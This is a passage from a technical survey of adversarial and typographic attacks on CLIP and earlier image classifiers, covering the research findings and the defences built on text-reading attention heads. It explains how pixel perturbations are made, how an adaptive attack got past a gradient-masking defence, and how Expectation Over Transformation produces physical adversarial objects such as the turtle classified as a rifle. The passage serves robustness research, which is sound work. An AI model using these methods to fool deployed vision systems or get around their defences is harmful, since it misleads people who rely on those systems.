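Individual high-level neurons were no less vulnerable to attack. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made 500,000 attacked images and recorded which ones activated the neurons of three ordinary classifiers. In VGG-16, neuron 147 of one late layer responded to bird heads in normal photographs. Among the attacked images, it responded to many kinds of objects, most of which the attack had made the network classify as birds. It did not respond to pictures of birds that the attack had made the network classify as something else. Across all three networks, the more a neuron specialised in a narrow group of classes, the more closely it followed the attacker's chosen label and the less it followed the content of the picture.

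This is much like what happens when dollar signs activate CLIP's finance neuron. But Dong and colleagues needed the weights of several networks and an optimisation for every picture, whereas adding dollar signs requires neither.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such small changes have such large effects because they alter patterns that people cannot see but that really help to classify pictures.

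They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change allowed, from a set Δ of permitted changes:

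E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faint texture's agreement with the label, y · f(x), averages 0.3, and that a permitted change can lower it by 0.5 in any picture. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so the texture favours the wrong class. If the agreement for an ear's shape averages 0.6 and the same attacker can lower it by only 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.5 and the shape stays useful. Ordinary training favours both features because both help predict the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse them.

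Two experiments support this. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly the features used by a robust network, which had been trained on attacked images. For each original picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same activations as for the original. Sabour and colleagues had used the same method for a different purpose. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was fairly robust. When Ilyas and colleagues built the set with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

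In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, then treated that label as correct. To a person, the new training set was full of mistakes, such as dogs labeled "cat". A new network trained only on this set still classified unaltered pictures well. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues allow that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

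If this view is right, CLIP should have the same weakness as older networks. The patterns that help it match pictures with captions need not be visible to people either. Tiny alterations to pixels should therefore change its answers, and neither its abstract concepts nor its ability to read should prevent this.

The definition can also cover the handwritten label, because robustness depends on Δ, the set of allowed changes, and the mathematics doesn't limit Δ to invisible ones. If Δ includes sticking a piece of paper on an apple, then writing, a useful feature for CLIP, is also non-robust, and the same theory covers both handwritten labels and pixel perturbations. But almost any feature is non-robust under such a broad Δ, and the theory no longer explains why the word "spider" activates the concept of a spider in CLIP but only disrupts an ordinary classifier.

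Another doubt is how far the account of Ilyas and colleagues extends beyond classifiers trained on labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues extracted robust and non-robust features from such classifiers and used them to train networks by other methods. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, a network trained on robust features had 79.1% of the accuracy of one trained on natural pictures, but a network trained on non-robust features had only 43.3%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

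Their contrastive method matched two altered copies of the same picture, whereas CLIP matches pictures with captions, which are much closer to labels. It is hard to tell from these results which side CLIP falls on. It may well rely on different hidden patterns than older classifiers do. That would weaken the claim that CLIP inherited exactly the old weakness, but it would not make CLIP any safer, as tests in its first week showed.

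### Pixels against stickers

Stanislav Fort attacked CLIP's zero-shot classification about a week after the model's release. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (January 2021), he reported that CLIP classified 87.37% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Fewer than 100 small steps along the gradient were typically enough to give a wrong label of his choice a probability above 90%, and the pictures still looked much the same.

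After OpenAI published its example of an apple with an "iPod" label in March, Fort wondered whether such a label could withstand a pixel attack. For *Pixels still beat text*, he wrote the ten class names on paper by hand and pasted images of them onto the test pictures. CLIP classified all 10,000 pictures correctly when each carried the correct name. These pictures were no harder to attack, however, and a small pixel perturbation made CLIP confidently classify a frog labeled "FROG" as an automobile.

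He then used both attacks on the same picture. A sticker with the wrong name changed CLIP's answer to that name, and a pixel perturbation then changed it to a third class. More stickers and perturbations could change it again, and CLIP's answer seemed to follow whichever came last.

This supports the rival view by showing that learning to read did not remove CLIP's old weakness. It does not show that the sticker works by the same means, and in Fort's opinion a sticker "should not be viewed as a traditional adversarial attack". CLIP could have both the old weakness and a new one.

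A follow-up ten days later supports the same view. Fort limited the perturbation to certain parts of the picture. One example used a picture of a bird with a "DEER" sticker, and the target was "automobile". CLIP's score for "automobile" was 98% when any pixels could be changed and 96% when only those outside the sticker could be. With the same limit on the size of each change, perturbations confined to the sticker often failed to change the answer. CLIP still partly recognized the word, and in one case the score for the true class, bird, began to rise as the word became harder to read.

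He also moved the perturbed "DEER" sticker onto new pictures, and CLIP identified the real object in them. The perturbation had weakened the word's effect, but it did not transfer to the new pictures as an attack in its own right.

These results don't fit well with the idea that stickers and pixel perturbations exploit the same weakness. Handwriting looks like a fairly robust feature in the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, with Δ limited to small pixel changes, because such changes do little to hide its large, dark strokes. The sticker would then fool CLIP with a robust feature, while the perturbation relies on features that are easy to disturb. But the evidence is thin, since Fort gives examples without success rates and suggests that the sticker's small area may explain the results. Perturbing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture would help distinguish the two explanations.

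Another result in his January post complicates this view. After perturbing a picture of an aeroplane until CLIP called it a "frog", he replaced the list of labels with synonyms, and CLIP called the same picture a "toad". Another aeroplane, perturbed towards "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though such vague descriptions worked much less reliably than synonyms. Fort took these matches as support for the hypothesis that the altered picture resembles the broad concept to CLIP, and that the attack does not just exploit a quirk of one label.

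The geometry of the embedding explains at least part of this. Suppose an attack moved the image embedding a short distance d straight towards the text embedding for "frog". Ignoring the small change in the vector's length, the score for any other text would rise by d times the cosine between that text and "frog". If "toad" had a cosine of 0.9 with "frog", its score would rise 90% as much as the score for "frog", and the score for a long description with a cosine of 0.7 would rise 70% as much. Real perturbations don't move the embedding in such a straight line, but they only have to come close for the scores of synonyms to rise too.

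Pixel attacks on CLIP therefore exploit how it arranges meanings, and in this respect CLIP differs from a classifier with a fixed list of outputs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a reason to expect some of this in older networks too. It describes non-robust features that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with the meaningful patterns of a class. A perturbation made of such features would carry some of the concept with it.

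### Whether the attack lives in the last layers

If pixel perturbations disturbed only the last layers, they would more closely resemble the weakness that OpenAI places among high-level concepts. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested this on ResNet152, a deep image classifier they had adapted to CIFAR-10. They trained a linear probe on each layer, attacked the network's final classification, and recorded how each probe classified the attacked images.

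Nearly all the probes still predicted the true class. Their accuracy fell only slightly until the last layers, and the probability of the attacker's label rose only there. When an attack made the network classify a picture of a dog as a car, most of the layers still represented a dog. When the researchers instead attacked the probe at an early, middle or late layer, its accuracy fell to zero, but layers in other parts of the network were much less affected.

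Something similar seems to hold for CLIP. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* reports early experiments on CLIP-based models in which attacks changed the outputs of probes for simple concepts, such as colour, only in the later layers.

These findings are compatible with the feature-matching attack. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the activations of their altered images, the pictures from early layers resembled the source image and those from late layers resembled the guide image. An attacker changes the activations in the layers that matter for the goal, and an attack on the final label only needs to change those in the last few layers.

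Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on the disagreement between layers. They combined the answers of many probes, reasoning that an attacker would then have to fool them all at once. The network received each picture at four resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. A rule called CrossMax rescaled the probes' scores so that no single probe or class could dominate, then used the third-highest score for each class instead of the average. They reported that their best networks, which they had not trained on attacked pictures, classified about 72% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. These results were close to or above the best at the time.

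The defence did not hold up. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that it suffered from gradient masking, which means that the gradients no longer led towards the adversarial examples that existed nearby. The random noise made the loss jump about from one run to the next, and CrossMax hid the useful directions. So they designed their perturbations on a copy of the network that took a plain average of the probes, and then used them on the real one. They also averaged the gradient over many runs to cancel out the noise. These are their results for CIFAR-10, on 100 test pictures, with changes of at most 8 out of 255 per pixel:

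| Attack | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, designed on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| With gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% |
| With more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

Using the better of two such attacks on each picture lowered the figure to 10.9%, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is below 72% because Zhang and colleagues tested the version with public code, while the highest figures came from larger combinations of models. An earlier version of their evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), gave even lower figures of 4% and 1%, but these were wrong because a bug had allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it.

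Zhang and colleagues tested how well the defence resisted attack, and their results do not contradict the finding that an ordinary attack leaves the true class readable in most layers. The mistake was to infer from this finding that the defence was safe. The middle layers of an attacked picture still represent a dog because the attacker had no reason to change them, but an attacker who targets those layers can change enough of them to defeat the defence.

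Even the separation between layers may depend on the network. *LAFEAT*, a study of attacks that use a network's internal features, describes a different image classifier in which an attack on the 17th convolutional layer disrupted features throughout the model and caused a misclassification.

Evidence from training also suggests that the vulnerability starts well before the last layers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that retraining only the early layers on attacked pictures made networks much more robust, while retraining only the late layers did not. Attacked pictures produced unusual activations at every level. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow likewise found in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* that all layers contribute to the robustness of such networks but the earlier ones matter more.

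This need not conflict with the probe results, because a probe shows only which class scores highest. An attacked image of a dog can produce slightly abnormal early activations that still score highest as a dog, and later layers can then amplify the abnormality until the network's answer changes. On this reading, the effect of pixel perturbations starts in the early layers and only later appears in the high-level concepts, which supports the view that these perturbations are an older and more general problem than CLIP's abstraction.

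A handwritten label probably fools CLIP in a different way, because ink on paper is common in photographs and the early layers can represent it quite accurately. If so, retraining those layers to ignore faint pixel patterns would do little to protect CLIP against such labels.

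## The view that the fault lies in a separable text-reading pathway

A handwritten label can only fool CLIP if CLIP can read it. On the third view, the ability to read causes the mistake, and CLIP could lose that ability while keeping its abstract concepts. If so, removing or blocking the reading should let CLIP recognise the labelled apple again and still do as well as before on pictures without writing. Several groups have tried this since 2022, and it has largely worked.

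### Separating spelling from seeing

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, began with two tests whose results seem to conflict. In the first, they used only CLIP's image network to compare photographs with pictures of the category names printed on a white background. A photograph of a playground was classified correctly if its representation was closer to that of the printed word "playground" than to that of any other name. This method correctly classified 15.6% of photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories, and 10.6% in ImageNet. Guessing would be right less than 0.3% of the time. CLIP's image network therefore links written words with the things they name, much as OpenAI claimed. The link is fairly weak, though, since ordinary zero-shot classification with the same plain labels scored 37.3% on Places365 and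 56.7% on ImageNet.

For the second test, they made pictures of 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters and had CLIP match each picture with its string. CLIP picked the right string for 61.8% of the pictures, compared with 76.4% for real English words. Almost none of these strings can have appeared in its training data, so CLIP must represent letters in a way that doesn't depend on what a word means.

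Materzyńska and colleagues then tried to pull the two abilities apart. They multiplied the image embedding v and the text embedding t by the same matrix W and compared the shorter vectors Wv and Wt. They trained one version of W to "forget to spell". Its training examples were photographs with a random word or nonsense string printed on them. Training moved the embedding of each such photograph towards that of the same photograph without text, and away from the string. A second version, "learn to spell", had the opposite goals. In both cases a penalty on

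‖I − WWᵀ‖

kept the rows of W close to unit length and at right angles to one another, so that W mostly selected directions that already existed in CLIP's embedding. Without this penalty, the "forget to spell" version classified only 12.9% of plain ImageNet photographs correctly.

The "learn to spell" version worked best with 64 dimensions instead of the original 512. It matched pictures of real words with the right string 91.9% of the time, up from 76.3%, but classified only 0.2% of ordinary photographs correctly. CLIP's embedding therefore contains a small set of directions that encode a lot about spelling and almost nothing about objects. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the third view.

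The separation was less clean in the other direction. "Forget to spell" reduced the share of word pictures that CLIP matched correctly to 1.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on plain ImageNet photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%. On ImageNet photographs with printed text, accuracy on the object rose from 33.0% to 40.6%. The text had lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points before the change and still lowered it by about 10 afterwards. CLIP may still have been able to read a little, since finding one string among 20,000 is a hard test. Or the text may already have changed the part of the embedding that represents objects, which removing the spelling afterwards could not undo. On 180 photographs of household objects with handwritten notes stuck to them, accuracy rose more, from 49.4% to 77.2%.

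Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP in Mirror*, found a way to do this without any training. A mirror image of a dog still looks like a dog, but mirrored writing is usually nonsense. When they flipped ordinary pictures, the cosine between the embeddings before and after averaged 0.985. With text in the pictures, it was 0.823. About 7% of the embedding's coordinates changed sign when they flipped a plain picture, and about 24% did when they flipped one with text. So they replaced the embedding v by

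v_visual = v_flip + v ⊙ M

where v_flip is the embedding of the mirrored picture, and M is 1 for each coordinate that kept its sign and 0 for the others. The symbol ⊙ means that the two vectors are multiplied coordinate by coordinate.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained one artificial word, placed before the class name in the label, so that attacked pictures would match their true labels. A second training goal kept the class names close to their original meaning. The prefix changes only the text embeddings, yet it recovers much of the lost accuracy. The embedding of an attacked picture must therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, and at least some of the error arises in the comparison with the labels.

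PAINT, which Ilharco and colleagues presented in 2022, changes the image network itself. They trained CLIP further on pictures with misleading text, then mixed the new weights with the original ones. Wang and colleagues compared all four methods on ViT-B/32, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Ten ordinary picture sets | The same sets with printed text | Three sets of photographed attacks |
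|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% |
| "Forget to spell" projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Learned prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |
| Mirror method | 62.0% | 50.1% | 68.7% |

The projection lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 12 points, while the mirror method does not lower it at all. The loss therefore seems to come from how the projection removes the text, and CLIP does not need to read to recognise most objects. The mirror method also raised accuracy on printed attacks from 23.6% to 48.5% in a CLIP model with a ResNet image network, the type Goh and colleagues studied. But Wang and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the written from the visual, because the two are deeply entangled.

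### Finding where the written word enters

These methods don't show where in the network a written word becomes part of the representation of the whole picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues traced this in five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The smallest, ViT-B, has 144 attention heads, and the largest, ViT-bigG, has 576.

They printed the name of a wrong category at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet categories. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. The gains came from the attention heads.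 The other component of each layer, which processes every position separately, tended to lower the accuracy of both probes.

The next step was to find the heads responsible. Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little or no writing and added text in a known place near the bottom. For each head they calculated a typographic attention score,

T = Σₓ [ Σ_{t in text} Aₜ(x) / Σₜ Aₜ(x) ]

where Aₜ(x) is the weight that the class token gives to patch t of picture x through that head. The upper sum runs over the patches that contain text and the lower one over all patches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head puts 0.30 of its weight on the class token itself and 0.70 on the patches, including 0.56 on the text. That picture adds 0.56/0.70 = 0.8 to the head's score. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and all of them were in the second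 half of the network. The probe for the written word began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contained these heads.

A high score does not prove that a head contributes to the error, so Hufe and colleagues tested the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. They set the head's contribution to the class token to zero and measured accuracy on pictures with and without text. If accuracy on the pictures with text improved, they kept the head switched off; otherwise they restored it and tested the next. They stopped when keeping another helpful head switched off would have brought the total loss of accuracy on pictures without text to one percentage point or more, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The final selection contained between 4.5% and 10.1% of a model's heads.

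A further experiment varied the influence of these heads gradually. Each head's weights add up to one, and Hufe and colleagues fixed the share α that goes to the class token itself:

new weights = [ α, (1 − α) · Aₜ / Σₜ Aₜ ]

At α = 0, everything the class token receives through that head comes from the image patches, and at α = 1, none of it does. Raising α weakened the attacks, and lowering it strengthened them. This is good causal evidence that the word reaches the class token through these heads.

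The highest-scoring head in ViT-B, in layer 6, seems to make a similar adjustment by itself. It gave more weight to the patches when a picture contained text. For a random pair of pictures, one with added text and one without, the weight was higher for the picture with text about 89% of the time. Many of the pictures without added text that had a high weight contained watermarks or copyright notices.

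Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on the ImageNet-100 pictures with text by 16.7 to 22.1 points, with the largest gain in ViT-G. Accuracy on plain ImageNet-100 never fell by more than 0.7 points. Hufe and colleagues also tried a simpler defence that detects the text in each picture and blurs it before CLIP processes the picture.

| Model | Heads switched off | Plain pictures, no defence | With text, no defence | With text, heads off | With text, writing blurred |
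|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurring the text recovered more accuracy than switching off the heads in every model, but it has to run on every picture, whereas switching off heads is a one-time change. Switching off the heads recovered about two thirds as much accuracy as blurring in ViT-G, and between 82% and 92% as much in the other four models. The full effect of the text is probably somewhat larger than the blurring results suggest, because the detector may miss some words and the blur may hide parts of the object. The selected heads account for most of the effect, but some of it evidently reaches the answer through other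 parts of the model.

### What the text heads pass on

Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not what that information is. A head could attend strongly to a patch containing writing but pass on only the patch's colour. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the content of each head's output in the last fifth of the layers.

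They built a dictionary of concepts for each head. If xᵢ is the output of head i in a layer with h heads, the dictionary computes

z = σ(W₁x₁, …, W_h x_h, plus a constant)

and a second matrix then uses z to predict what the whole attention layer adds to the network. The function σ keeps only the 128 largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a few entries have to account for each output. Because every matrix Wᵢ receives the output of only one head, each entry in z belongs to a single head. Training used ImageNet pictures without their labels.

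Liu and colleagues describe some entries that respond to pictures of the same sort of object, such as Siamese cats, and others that respond to pictures with nothing in common except similar writing. One of the second kind responded to words resembling "Tamron" and "Tabor". To tell the two kinds apart automatically, the researchers gave each entry a clarity score, which is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the pictures that activated it. The score is high for an entry that responds to cats and low for one that responds to writing on unrelated objects. A head's score is the average over its entries.

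A second score measures how far an entry depends on the patches that contain text. Let aⱼ be the head's weight on patch j, gⱼ the amount of the entry's concept in that patch, and b = Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ the total that the head passes on. The derivative of b with respect to the raw attention value for patch j is

aⱼ (gⱼ − b)

Suppose a head puts half its weight on a text patch. If every patch contains the same amount of the concept, say 1, then b is also 1 and the derivative is zero, regardless of how much weight the text gets. If the text patch contains 2 and the others contain nothing, b is again 1, but the derivative is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The score compares the average positive derivative for text patches with the average for the rest, so it depends on both the weight on a patch and its content.

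Although the two scores rely on quite different measurements, heads with low clarity generally had high text scores across the last fifth of the layers in five encoders. Liu and colleagues selected the extreme heads in each layer and set their α to 1, so the class token received nothing from the picture through those heads.

They also tested whether switching off any set of late heads would work. For each encoder, they drew 20 random sets of the same size as the set chosen by clarity. On average, switching off a random set changed accuracy on pictures with text by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the encoder, and lowered accuracy on plain pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Switching off the heads chosen by clarity raised accuracy on pictures with text by 12.8 to 23.3 points. This beat the best of the 20 random sets in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. The choice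 of heads clearly matters, but a lucky random choice can also help a good deal.

In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes and re-ranked the heads by text score. The ranking hardly changed in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed moderately in ViT-H (0.79). The heads as a whole respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable, but individual dictionary entries can be more selective. When the researchers used 100 different words, 69% of the text entries in one late layer of ViT-B had the same word on at least five of the ten pictures that activated them most. The class token thus seems to receive information about which word is present, not just that there is writing.

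Other work suggests that the pathway extends beyond a few late heads. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary on the combined activations of each layer and turned down the entries that responded to writing. This protected CLIP best in the middle layers. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for the connections between components that carry the attack. They estimated a direction v that separates attacked from clean pictures at each component in this circuit, and subtracted it from the activations h whenever it was present:

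h′ = h − s · max(c, 0) · v, with c = (h · v) / |v|²

Here, s sets the strength of the correction. Żukowska and colleagues report that switching off such a circuit can defend CLIP against typographic attacks. Both results are compatible with Hufe and colleagues' probes, which examined only the class token. Image patches that contain writing must represent the letters before any head can pass them on, so engineers may be able to interrupt the process at several points.

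### How the defences compare

The same group has also published a simpler method. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, skipped the dictionary and drew random directions in each head's output. Most random directions mean nothing in particular, but with enough draws a few will line up with a concept. If each draw has a chance p of doing so, the number K needed for a success probability P is

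K ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

If p is 1%, for example, 459 draws give a 99% chance of at least one success. The researchers then applied the same kind of text score to these directions. The search used 1,280 pictures and took less than a minute per encoder on one processor.

The table gives the average accuracy of five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG. The figures come from the two studies by Liu and colleagues, who also tested the learned prefix and the method from Hufe and colleagues. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 attack pictures from Azuma and Matsui. The next two columns give results on photographs of objects with sticky notes. The last column gives results on pictures to which an image editor added signs, speech balloons and other realistic text.

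| Defence | Plain ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Notes, Materzyńska set | Notes, PAINT set | Added realistic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Learned prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Heads chosen by attention | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| Dictionary, clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
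| Dictionary, text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity score, only when abnormal | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text score, only when abnormal | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

The most striking result is the rise from 45.6% to 82.4% on the Materzyńska photographs, with a loss of 1.0 point on plain pictures. This result calls for some caution, because the set has fewer than 200 pictures and the undefended encoders averaged about 51% on it in the study with random directions. Choosing heads by attention also scored higher in the original results than in this comparison, at 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the first three attack sets. The ranking of the newer methods is therefore less certain than the general finding that they all help.

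The last two rows show a version that leaves the heads alone unless they behave unusually. Liu and colleagues measured the length φ of the vector that each selected head adds to the class token. On pictures without text, they recorded its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The defence then switches off a head for a particular picture only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

with the threshold θ tuned on a separate set of attacked pictures. In ViT-bigG, this reduced the cost of the clarity version on plain pictures from 3.3 points to 0.4. Some of the protection was lost, but most of it remained.

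Random directions did about as well as the trained dictionaries, so an encoder's text heads are evidently not hard to find. This supports the view that the pathway is real and not a product of one method. The clarity score is still a rough guide to individual heads. When Liu and colleagues switched off heads one at a time, the score's rank correlation with the actual benefit was 0.71 in ViT-B and only 0.40 in ViT-H.

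### What remains after the heads are off

The defended encoders still make many errors. In the study with random directions, the undefended encoders classified 38% of the RTA-100 pictures as the written word on average, and the defended ones still did so for 17%. On the Materzyńska photographs, the share fell from about 48% to 21%.

The altered models can also still read, though much less well. Hufe and colleagues tested them on IIIT5K, a set of cropped photographs of words, by having each model pick the right word from a list. Accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. With the shorter list, ViT-B dropped from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG from 74.8% to 54.5%, so ViT-bigG has clearly kept some information about text. Hufe and colleagues advise against using these models where reading is useful, which would include recognising a shop by its sign or a medicine by its label. Liu and colleagues left the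 effect on reading for future work.

In some settings this loss hardly matters. Hufe and colleagues applied the method to a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, misleading text reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the text heads raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on the pictures without text was slightly higher with the text heads off.

The defences do much less for vision-language models. Switching off what a head sends to the class token leaves information about the text in the patch vectors, which many vision-language models pass on to the language model. Liu and colleagues therefore set the whole output of the selected heads to zero. They tested this on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Gemma-3 12B answered 3,000 of 3,166 questions correctly without the text, but only 1,605 on the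 easiest set of attacks. The defence raised this to 1,636, or 1,653 if it acted only on abnormal heads. Qwen3-VL 8B gave 67 more correct answers with the defence, and InternVL3.5 8B gave no more. On Gemma-3 12B, zeroing an equal number of random heads worked about as well as zeroing the selected ones on the easy and medium attacks. For these models, the studies have not isolated a pathway that accounts for much of the error.

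None of the results so far involved an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot compute gradients for the choice of a word. But an attacker doesn't need gradients to try many words, fonts, sizes and positions and keep whichever works best. Noever and Miller Noever found in 2021 that such details could decide whether an attack succeeded. Liu and colleagues write that strongly warped or very faint lettering could plausibly get around their own defence. An attacker might also get around the version that reacts only to abnormal activity by finding text that keeps the heads' activity just below the threshold.

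Wang and colleagues come closest to considering an attacker who adapts to the defence. Using only the embedding of the mirrored picture protected slightly better than their full formula, with an average accuracy of 56.0% over 13 attack sets, compared with 54.4%. But if the attacker mirrors the picture first, the defence turns the writing back the right way round, and accuracy falls to 37.6%, the same as with no defence, which is why they added the second term to their formula. It doesn't help with words such as "mom", which look nearly the same in a mirror. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence against pixel perturbations also looked strong until Zhang and colleagues designed attacks for it, so the figures for text defences are best read as results against attackers who don't adapt.

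### Whether the pathway refutes OpenAI's explanation

The success of these defences shows that a typographic attack requires the model to read the text, which Goh and colleagues never disputed. It doesn't show that abstraction plays no part. Even if OpenAI is right that "$$$" makes CLIP report a piggy bank by activating its representation of finance, information about the characters still has to travel from the image patches to the final embedding, and blocking it on the way would stop the attack.

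The spelling directions that Materzyńska and colleagues found are a more serious challenge. They exist in both the image and the text embeddings, which is why CLIP can match a picture of a nonsense string with the string itself. An apple labelled "iPod" could therefore score highly for the caption "a photo of an iPod" even if CLIP had no concept of an iPod, because both embeddings contain the same spelling. CLIP's training encourages this shortcut, since captions often repeat words visible in the picture.

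This explanation is simpler than OpenAI's and would cover most of the attacks in this part of the research. The attack sets generally use the name of a wrong category as the misleading text, so a match in spelling is enough to produce the error. The explanation also fits Teker and colleagues' finding that scrambled colour words did not mislead CLIP the way real ones did, since the scrambled letters would not match a label.

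But spelling cannot explain why "$$$" led to "piggy bank" or "meow" to "Siamese cat" in OpenAI's tests. In Materzyńska and colleagues' own first test, photographs of playgrounds matched pictures of the word "playground" even though the photographs did not need to contain the word, so that link doesn't depend on shared spelling either. The third view is therefore stronger for labels that name the wrong answer than for text that only suggests it.

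A direct test would repeat OpenAI's attacks with "$$$" and "meow" while the text heads are off, and record the activity of the neurons or directions that represent finance and cats. If the attacks failed and those representations stayed inactive, text would reach the concepts through the heads. If the representations were active but the attacks still failed, the concepts would matter less than OpenAI thought. Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such an experiment. Pictures without writing would provide another test. If a drawing of coins, which has no letters for the text heads to pass on, also made CLIP output "piggy bank", reading could not be the whole cause.

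## Whether earlier vision systems could be fooled through concepts

Well before CLIP, researchers fooled image classifiers with stickers, printed objects and pasted photographs. Those classifiers had learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, without captions or training in reading. If one of them erred because of what an added object represented, this kind of mistake requires neither captions nor reading, and OpenAI's attack had a precedent.

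### A turtle that passes for a rifle

An ordinary pixel perturbation is fragile. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out that it often stops working once a camera captures the altered picture from a new angle or in different light. They therefore built such changes into the optimisation, a method they call Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker chooses a set T of transformations t, such as rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, and searches for the altered image x′ that maximises

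E over t in T of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's label, d measures the visible difference from the original x, and λ sets the penalty on that difference. At each step, the algorithm draws random transformations, averages the derivatives over them, and adjusts the image.

Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities favours patterns that work from every angle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pattern gives the target a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while another gives it 60% from both. The average logarithm is about −2.3 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the algorithm chooses the second.

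For a solid object, x is its coloured surface texture, and each t renders the object from a random viewpoint. For a fixed viewpoint, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the derivatives are easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier.

| Test | Share classified as the attacker's target |
|---|---|
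| 1,000 flat pictures under random transformations | 96.4% |
| 200 textures on simulated 3D objects | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% ("rifle") |
| 3D-printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% ("espresso") |

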